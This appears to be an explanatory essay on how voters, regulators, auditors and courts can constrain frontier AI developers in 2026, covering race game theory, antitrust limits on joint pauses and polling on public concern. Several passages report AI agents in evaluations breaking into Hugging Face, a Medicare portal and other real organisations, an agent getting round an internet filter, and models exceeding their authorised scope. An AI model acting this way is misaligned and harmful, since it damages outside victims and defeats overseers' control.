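# Governing AI from outside the companies: citizen participation, regulation and public attention

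## What outside governance is and where outsiders can act

Outside governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is constraint on AI companies by people and institutions that those companies do not employ or control. Voters, campaigners, town councils, independent evaluators, legislators and regulators can all exercise it. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. In late 2026, the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by running text, code and other data through thousands of specialised chips. The model can then answer questions, write software, or act as an "agent", a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself.

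In the United States, most of this constraint was not yet in place at the end of 2026. In September, six chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that several AI bills were circulating in Congress, with no consensus on which ideas would reach a final text.

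### The four levers, and what is not one of them

Outsiders have four levers, or means of changing what a developer does: public attention, citizen participation, monitoring and regulation.

Public attention has no legal force, but it can influence people who have power over a developer, mostly politicians who want votes and customers who can take their money elsewhere. Its strength depends on salience, meaning how much an issue affects a person's decisions, which is different from their opinion on it. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A senator can learn from that figure which side people take, but not how many would change their vote over it.

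Citizen participation gives members of the public a part in the decision itself. It can range from a simple speaking slot at a planning hearing to a full citizens' assembly. Organisers choose the assembly's members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

Monitoring means finding out what a developer is doing and reporting it to someone who can act. This is usually done through a third-party audit, in which an independent body examines the developer's safety practices or models. Where nobody monitors a developer, the public depends on the developer's own account. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies.

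Regulation is binding law enforced by an agency or a court. The strongest regulation includes stop power, the legal authority to block, suspend or withdraw a model or a training run.

The different forms of outside pressure reinforce one another. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and several states had begun to pass their own laws.

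Developers also constrain themselves through their boards, safety teams and written policies. Some of these inside controls are serious. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September, it gave access to a limited set of organisations first and to paying subscribers afterwards, but it could have chosen a different order.

Anthropic has a more elaborate control of this kind. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the claim. METR's researchers spent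 11 weeks inside the company and concluded that progress was running at about twice the pace of a year before, which is at the threshold or very near it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR is hard to classify as either inside or outside. Anthropic does not employ METR's staff, and McCandlish says they had complete independence in forming their conclusions. But companies decide whether to give groups like METR access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and they can later withdraw it. METR is therefore an outsider, but it has no authority of its own.

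### Where outsiders can reach a model

Developers need chips to train a frontier model. The US Department of Commerce controls exports of this hardware, as Vermeer notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. This authority does not cover what American developers do with chips at home. Congress can also summon the suppliers. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, over a security matter that could have let more powerful chips reach China.

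AI chips are housed in data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Authority over these things is old and mostly local. Councils and county boards grant or refuse zoning and building permits, while utilities and the state commissions that oversee them decide grid connections and tariffs. None of these bodies needs expertise in AI to refuse a data centre, but a building permit gives a council very little say over the models a developer trains there.

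Once training begins, outsiders have far fewer ways to intervene. Only a legislature can create the power to stop a training run, and Congress had not done so by early December 2026. Federal safety standards, mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation were still proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable was campaigning for a halt to all frontier development. The European Union does have a general AI law, the AI Act.

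Outside evaluators do take part in the next stage, testing, on the terms described above. Incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do damage at this stage too. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers; independent groups have since published reports on the attack. Agents under test also entered the Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI responded in part with a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will exceed its permitted scope. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that an earlier model without production safeguards went beyond the authorised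 target 48% of the time and that Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures for its own models, on a test it wrote. A rule that covers only what a company offers to the public would not have covered any of these incidents, because they happened in tests.

Such a rule would also miss a good deal of use, because developers use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them at all. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the acceleration that METR found were unreleased and finished training between July and October. Staff who used the most capable of them reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence of the true gain, but it is decent evidence that the company was relying heavily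 on a model that outsiders could not buy.

Many more people can influence a model after its release. Customers can refuse to pay for it, people it has harmed can take claims to court, and the agencies that supervise banks or hospitals can act on its use there. Some members of Congress want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. Such a switch works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. If the developer publishes the weights, other people will have copies that no order to the developer can recall.

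Outsiders therefore have a fair amount of authority over land and sales, but little over the stages in between, when companies train and test models and use them to help build the next ones.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made an argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that helps explain that gap. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, a society has to know what they are and be able to change the technology, and Collingridge held that it can seldom do both at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its consequences to justify controlling it. His best-known version of the argument, which appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the consequences are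 plain, control has become "costly and slow", in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

Politics helps explain the second half of the dilemma. As a technology spreads, people and firms adjust to it, and those who profit from it organise to keep it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this as constituencies building up around the technology. This process is well under way with AI. AP reports that Trump regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which will give many more people a stake in its growth.

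Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error, and managing entrenchment early. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI instead relies on giant data centres controlled by a few companies. This concentration makes it harder to change course, but it also makes the industry easier to monitor, since inspectors would have few places to visit. Almost every proposal for governing AI involves a tension between these two effects.

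Fast progress worsens both sides of the dilemma. METR tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If that rate held, it would grow about seventeenfold in a year and nearly 300-fold over a two-year Congress. A committee that opened hearings on one generation of models would be voting on rules for a very different one. In METR's investigation of Anthropic, scores on the company's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

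It is also getting harder to know what AI systems can do. In a METR update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in everyday research than the METR trend would suggest. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October. If he is right, outsiders have more time than the doubling rate implies, and the 300-fold figure above is a poor guide to anything outside a benchmark. But his case rests on data that two companies chose to publish, and he could say little about Anthropic because it had released nothing comparable. In November 2026, well-informed people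 still could not agree on how capable existing models were, so the first half of Collingridge's dilemma (too little knowledge) still applied when the second half (too little control) had already begun to apply as well.

### Why nuclear technology, biotechnology and aviation

Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the successes, along with civil aviation and early gene research. It argues that in all three fields people knew little about the dangers but had strong enough means of control to compensate. Engineers could build several layers of safety into reactors and aircraft. Most of the risk came from relatively few facilities or from highly standardised designs. Public funders could halt a line of gene research by withholding money. The article acknowledges that a few decades without catastrophe may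 reflect luck, and it counts nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons as unsolved problems.

Each field also resembles AI in a particular way. Nuclear technology has civilian and military uses, requires rare expertise, and raises fears of global catastrophe. Altman has suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In biotechnology, as in AI, researchers were often the first to warn about their own work. Aviation is a familiar example of a complex system in which failures are rare but deadly.

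| | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology in the 1970s | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical materials | Fissile material, scarce and trackable | Cell cultures and benchtop equipment | Aircraft of standard design | Chips and data centres, but the product is a file |
| Number of actors | Governments; ten states have ever had weapons | A small research community in ordinary university laboratories | Many operators, few designs | A few developers at the frontier, more behind them |
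| Visibility of harm | Unmistakable after Hiroshima and Chernobyl | Hypothetical when scientists drew up their rules | Immediate and public | Often unknown until a company discloses it |
| Ease of copying | Knowledge leaks; material has to be produced | Organisms can multiply once they escape | Low | Exact copies at almost no cost |

Efforts against nuclear proliferation concentrated on physical materials that inspectors could monitor, because secrets could not be recovered once they were out. Vermeer therefore thinks the nuclear model is useful for AI only if AI has physical assets that someone can monitor and control. Chips are the obvious candidate, but they would stop being one if developers could build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware. For the problem of copying, encryption software is a closer precedent, though campaigners seldom mention it. The US government restricted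 its export for about two decades. Determined users obtained it anyway, American firms lost sales, and the deliberately weakened versions left security holes that specialists were still finding in 2023.

The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging precedent and probably the most misleading one. Leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and laboratories complied. Vermeer attributes this to a small community with a narrow technical question and broad agreement that the risks were real. AI researchers have no such agreement, and a 2023 call for a moratorium on some AI work was ignored, even by many of its signatories. He allows that an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk might change that. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser also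 dispute the usual account. They argue that the scientists' self-restraint was a small part of a longer process in which city governments and residents also set the terms. They find that self-restraint was also weak in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Some refused, and he could not force them. Soviet physicists then noticed that fewer fission papers were appearing in journals and took this as confirmation that fission mattered.

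Aviation differs from AI most sharply in politics and in evidence. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, hardly anyone opposes strict control of air safety, and people argue only over the details. No such consensus exists for AI, which the article places among its hardest cases because the term covers so many different capabilities. Since the article was written, frontier development has become concentrated in a few companies and sites, which makes it rather more like the aviation industry than "AI" in general was. The evidence still differs, because a plane crash happens in public and leaves wreckage for investigators to collect, whereas a break-in by an AI agent leaves logs, many of which belong to the company whose model did it.

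## Why one developer cannot slow down alone

Whenever someone asks frontier developers to slow down, they say much the same thing, that a rival would overtake them and the world would be no safer. In effect, they claim there is a competitive limit beyond which more caution would make a developer lose its position. Outsiders need to know how close that limit is. If it is very close, a campaign against one company can win little, and pressure has to reach all of them at once. If the companies are exaggerating, outsiders can ask much more of each of them.

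The companies mostly talk about pacing, which means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development. That may involve slowing it without stopping it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pace or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
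| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pace do not solve it, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

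Real companies face this choice repeatedly, which makes it easier to sustain a slowdown. Suppose each developer paces until the other races, and then races for good. A developer that cheats gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses two points in every later round (1 instead of 3). It no longer gains by cheating if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this works only if each developer can see when the other cheats, and if the cheat's lead stays small enough for others to punish it afterwards. Both conditions are hard to meet in AI development, because training happens out of sight and a developer whose models speed up its own research may soon be impossible to catch up with.

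### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster, which the two-developer game leaves out. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

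Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε:

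- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win, so it gains εse/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n.

Teams keep trimming until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding teams or enmity pushes the risk up. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

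| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes very few precautions when the gap between them is small. A team that knows only its own capability takes greater risks if it is weak. More teams usually mean more danger, but in this last case adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

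Because of public leaderboards, today's developers are fairly close to the situation in the bottom row of the table. That should worry anyone who wants outsiders to publish more about capabilities. However, auditors would mainly supply information about rivals' precautions, which the model does not include.

The model is also harsher than reality in some ways. It has one race and one prize, and safety always slows developers down. Dario Amodei disputes that last assumption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but he also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is very real.

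### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic once pledged to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable its models are, and the company removed it in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the bottom row of the table behaves very similarly, taking care when it is far ahead. A pledge on those terms gives the least protection when the race is tightest, which is when the public would most want it.

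In a June essay, Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

On 28 July, employees across the industry published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signers when the AI blogger thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools ..." automated AI development. Their reason was the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally.

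Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the request did not call on any company to slow down at the time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" hid how bad many signers thought things were. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, since it let people who agreed on little else sign.

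One count, which used LinkedIn for staff numbers, found that signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI arm DeepMind. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff who signed were therefore hardly defying management. The statement is good evidence that many people in rival companies, including senior ones, describe their situation as a race they cannot leave on their own, but weaker evidence that they are right.

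In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry has to improve its models more slowly. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically since about the summer, and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater capabilities. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

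Under Amodei's plan, companies would first give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and not to a slower pace, which Amodei placed in the steps that need other people's cooperation. This choice is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, but also with a company wanting credit for restraint before it has to exercise much.

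Altman agreed and promised to match the evaluator commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not limit companies' internal use, which is the part of the race that worries Amodei most.

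By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this, and asks whether Amodei would still oppose a pause that included everyone. The question is fair, because someone who wants to stop but cannot do it alone should welcome a pause that binds all their rivals.

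### The pauses that did happen

Companies did stop some work on their own in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused training for upcoming products for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

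OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got round the filter meant to keep it off the internet. The company said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

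OpenAI stayed at the frontier despite these pauses, at least in the short run. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the big run. But the effects of losing a month of training may appear only in later models, and shelving a release loses sales immediately. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, and thezvi judges that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not.

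Government restrictions on releases have provided a similar test. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both companies still led the field in the autumn.

Campaigners and legislators had little to do with the first of OpenAI's pauses, which Altman said the breach had forced. Outsiders still mattered, because Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. That would have made it harder for OpenAI to handle the matter privately.

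All of this suggests that developers have some room to slow down before competition stops them. A leading developer can lose weeks and stay in front. But these pauses were short, and most were to fix something that had gone wrong. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, and nobody has shown that a company could give up that much time alone.

### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma at all

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people accept the AI race too readily. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an ordinary arms race, a prisoner's dilemma in which building weapons uses up one unit and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everybody loses ten units.

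Each player's best choice now depends on what the other does. If both build, each can expect −6. If only one builds, the builder can expect −1 and the other −10. If neither builds, both stay at 0. A player should therefore build if the other builds, because −6 is better than −10, and hold back if the other holds back, because 0 is better than −1. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

So which game the developers are in depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile if that chance is below 45%, and building when the other developer is also building is worthwhile if it is below 90%. The developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma only below 45%. Grace says she made up these payoffs, and human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of a research programme. If the loss is 100 times that cost instead, the 45% threshold falls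 to about 8%.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A developer that shared his estimate and took the risk seriously would gladly slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

In a prisoner's dilemma, outsiders have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties, but in an assurance game they may only need to give each developer good evidence that the others are slowing down. Anthropic's offer in June sounds like an assurance game, because a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if it were certain that everyone else had stopped. But Anthropic risked little by making the offer while nobody could verify a pause.

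Grace also built a model in which caution is the best reply even to a rival racing at full speed. The model assumes that a company's safety work is half as useful to its rival as to itself, so a company that invests in safety makes the likely winner safer. The result is sensitive to the numbers, and she says her models probably are not very good, but they still undermine the idea that unilateral caution is always wasted. I think the weak point in the companies' argument is that they tend to count the lead they would lose but not the safety their rivals would gain.

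### Who gains from saying it

It is also convenient for a company to believe that it cannot stop alone, because responsibility then falls on its rivals and the government, and the company can carry on in the meantime.

Critics make two accusations. The first is that the companies do not mean what they say. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who sponsored one of the state AI safety laws, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that tech companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. Anthropic, meanwhile, was preparing to sell shares. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's September essay, but he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face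 value.

The other accusation is that the companies really do want strict rules, because the rules would benefit them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market. On this view, the rules would hurt smaller developers and those who publish their models' weights.

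Lobbying records test both accusations better than essays do. A company that only wants an excuse will oppose binding rules, as Bores says OpenAI did. A company that wants protection from competitors will support rules that are expensive for newcomers and resist those that slow the leaders. Amodei's November proposals include speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would bind Anthropic before almost anyone else. That counts against the second accusation, though Anthropic gives up much less by proposing limits than it would under a law.

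Some of the people describing a race had little to gain from it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. He said neither company was acting responsibly.

### Why they cannot simply agree

If everyone would prefer mutual pacing, the obvious solution is a contract. On 3 September, five state legislators called for something like one in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked the developers to negotiate a pacing framework jointly, set it up immediately and let third parties verify it.

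Such a framework could expose the companies to antitrust lawsuits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, which is called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without hearing any justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling products.

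A safety motive may not be a legal defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might treat a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe more favorably. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, class actions, and state attorneys general who need not follow a lenient federal policy.

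How much risk the companies run depends on the design. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, works through a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett called coordinated pausing. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and stop comparable work too. They all resume once they have met set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

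- **Voluntary pausing.** Developers promise nothing and respond only to public pressure. Antitrust law is hardly a concern, because there is no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement.** Developers sign a contract with one another to test, notify and pause. This carries the greatest risk, since a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
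- **A legal requirement.** A law or regulation orders the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. Voluntary pausing is legally safe largely because it lacks these features.

It also leaves the companies mistrusting each other. Felstead thinks the 2023 call for a moratorium failed because no developer could be confident that the others would follow. Companies do still cooperate in some ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, which didn't require either company to slow down.

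Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", but he does not want to wait for Congress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. Common testing standards are much safer legally than a shared limit on the pace of development, but they do less to slow the race.

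The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by saying which safety agreements they would judge under the rule of reason, but their guidance would not bind private plaintiffs. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which could shield ordinary collusion. A few companies allowed to agree on how fast to develop their products would also be well placed to agree on prices.

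## How public attention becomes political pressure

A government can require all AI developers to accept a limit that none of them will accept alone. But elected officials seldom take on a wealthy industry unless they expect voters to care. Public attention turns into pressure on AI companies in several steps. An event happens, journalists cover it, people form an opinion, and the issue becomes important enough to them to affect what they do. Then somebody with power over a developer has to respond, whether a legislator, a customer, an employee or an investor. The process can stop at any of these steps, and it often did in 2026.

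### From an event to the news

In political science, a focusing event is one that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a 1997 definition by Thomas Birkland, a scholar of disaster policy. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm must be concentrated in one place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have much effect.

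*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) uses natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples and finds that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups often mobilise afterwards, some to expand the issue and others to contain it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get enormous attention, but they seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that each side of such a divisive issue fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

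The July attack on Hugging Face meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable victim, and it suggested that much worse could happen. But few voters had heard of Hugging Face, and nobody was injured. In AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), Sam Altman says this was the first security incident he felt "very viscerally", and that he was a little surprised more people did not react the same way. To share his alarm, people needed to know that the agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment and why it mattered that they had got out, which takes much more explaining than an oil spill.

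The type of journalist who covers a story also matters. Nisbet (2006) studied 25 years of reporting on plant biotechnology in the New York Times and the Washington Post to help explain why the subject caused so little controversy in the United States. The factors included the type of journalist assigned and the amount of attention from opinion pages. A break-in by AI agents naturally goes to technology reporters, while a rise in electricity bills goes directly to political and local reporters.

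A single event is rarely enough to change policy. According to DeLeo and colleagues, opportunities for new policy tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, and they close fairly soon after the public and the media move on. Incidents accumulated in 2026, from the Australian Medicare portal to Anthropic's three breaches. But much of the case for worrying about AI rests on measurements of what models can do, which are more like the rising case counts of an epidemic than like a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19, a slow and long-lasting crisis, took over the agendas of Congress and the press but had not yet produced robust lessons for policy.

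### What the 2026 polls measured

By the autumn, most Americans had an opinion about AI. Four polls nevertheless give very different impressions of how much they cared.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | The speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 23% said "crucial", 33% "a major factor" |
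| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| Gallup | How AI and data centres compared with other issues | 10th of 11 |

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports the exit-poll figures, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports the last two results. The four results are compatible because they measure different things. In the AP-NORC poll, people say which side they are on, and they give up nothing by agreeing. In the exit poll, voters rate the weight of one issue, and they can call as many issues "major" as they like. The New York Times/Siena question allows only one answer, so respondents who pick AI must choose it over the cost of living.

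Suppose every voter ranked prices first, corruption second and AI third, and thought all three very important. The exit poll would show AI as a major factor for 100% of them, while the New York Times/Siena poll would show it as the top issue for none.

Researchers who study salience often prefer questions that make people choose among issues. Lavertu, for example, uses Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the nation, arguing that it tracks the public's priorities much better than counts of newspaper mentions. But a forced choice can understate an issue's influence on votes. If two candidates sound alike on prices, a voter may choose between them based on the issue he or she ranks third. None of these polls measured how often that happens.

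The exit-poll figure has other weaknesses. Voters who had already chosen a Democrat, and had heard that candidate attack data centres for months, might well call the issue a major factor afterwards. The question also links AI to data centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in The Conversation, describes its researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their community. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Many of the 56% may therefore have been worried about water and electricity.

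Concern about AI and data centres crossed party lines. The Cato Institute puts the share calling them a crucial or major issue at 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republicans did not want a new data centre in their area, and that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For most of them, the issue did not matter enough to change their vote.

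### What the AI money bought

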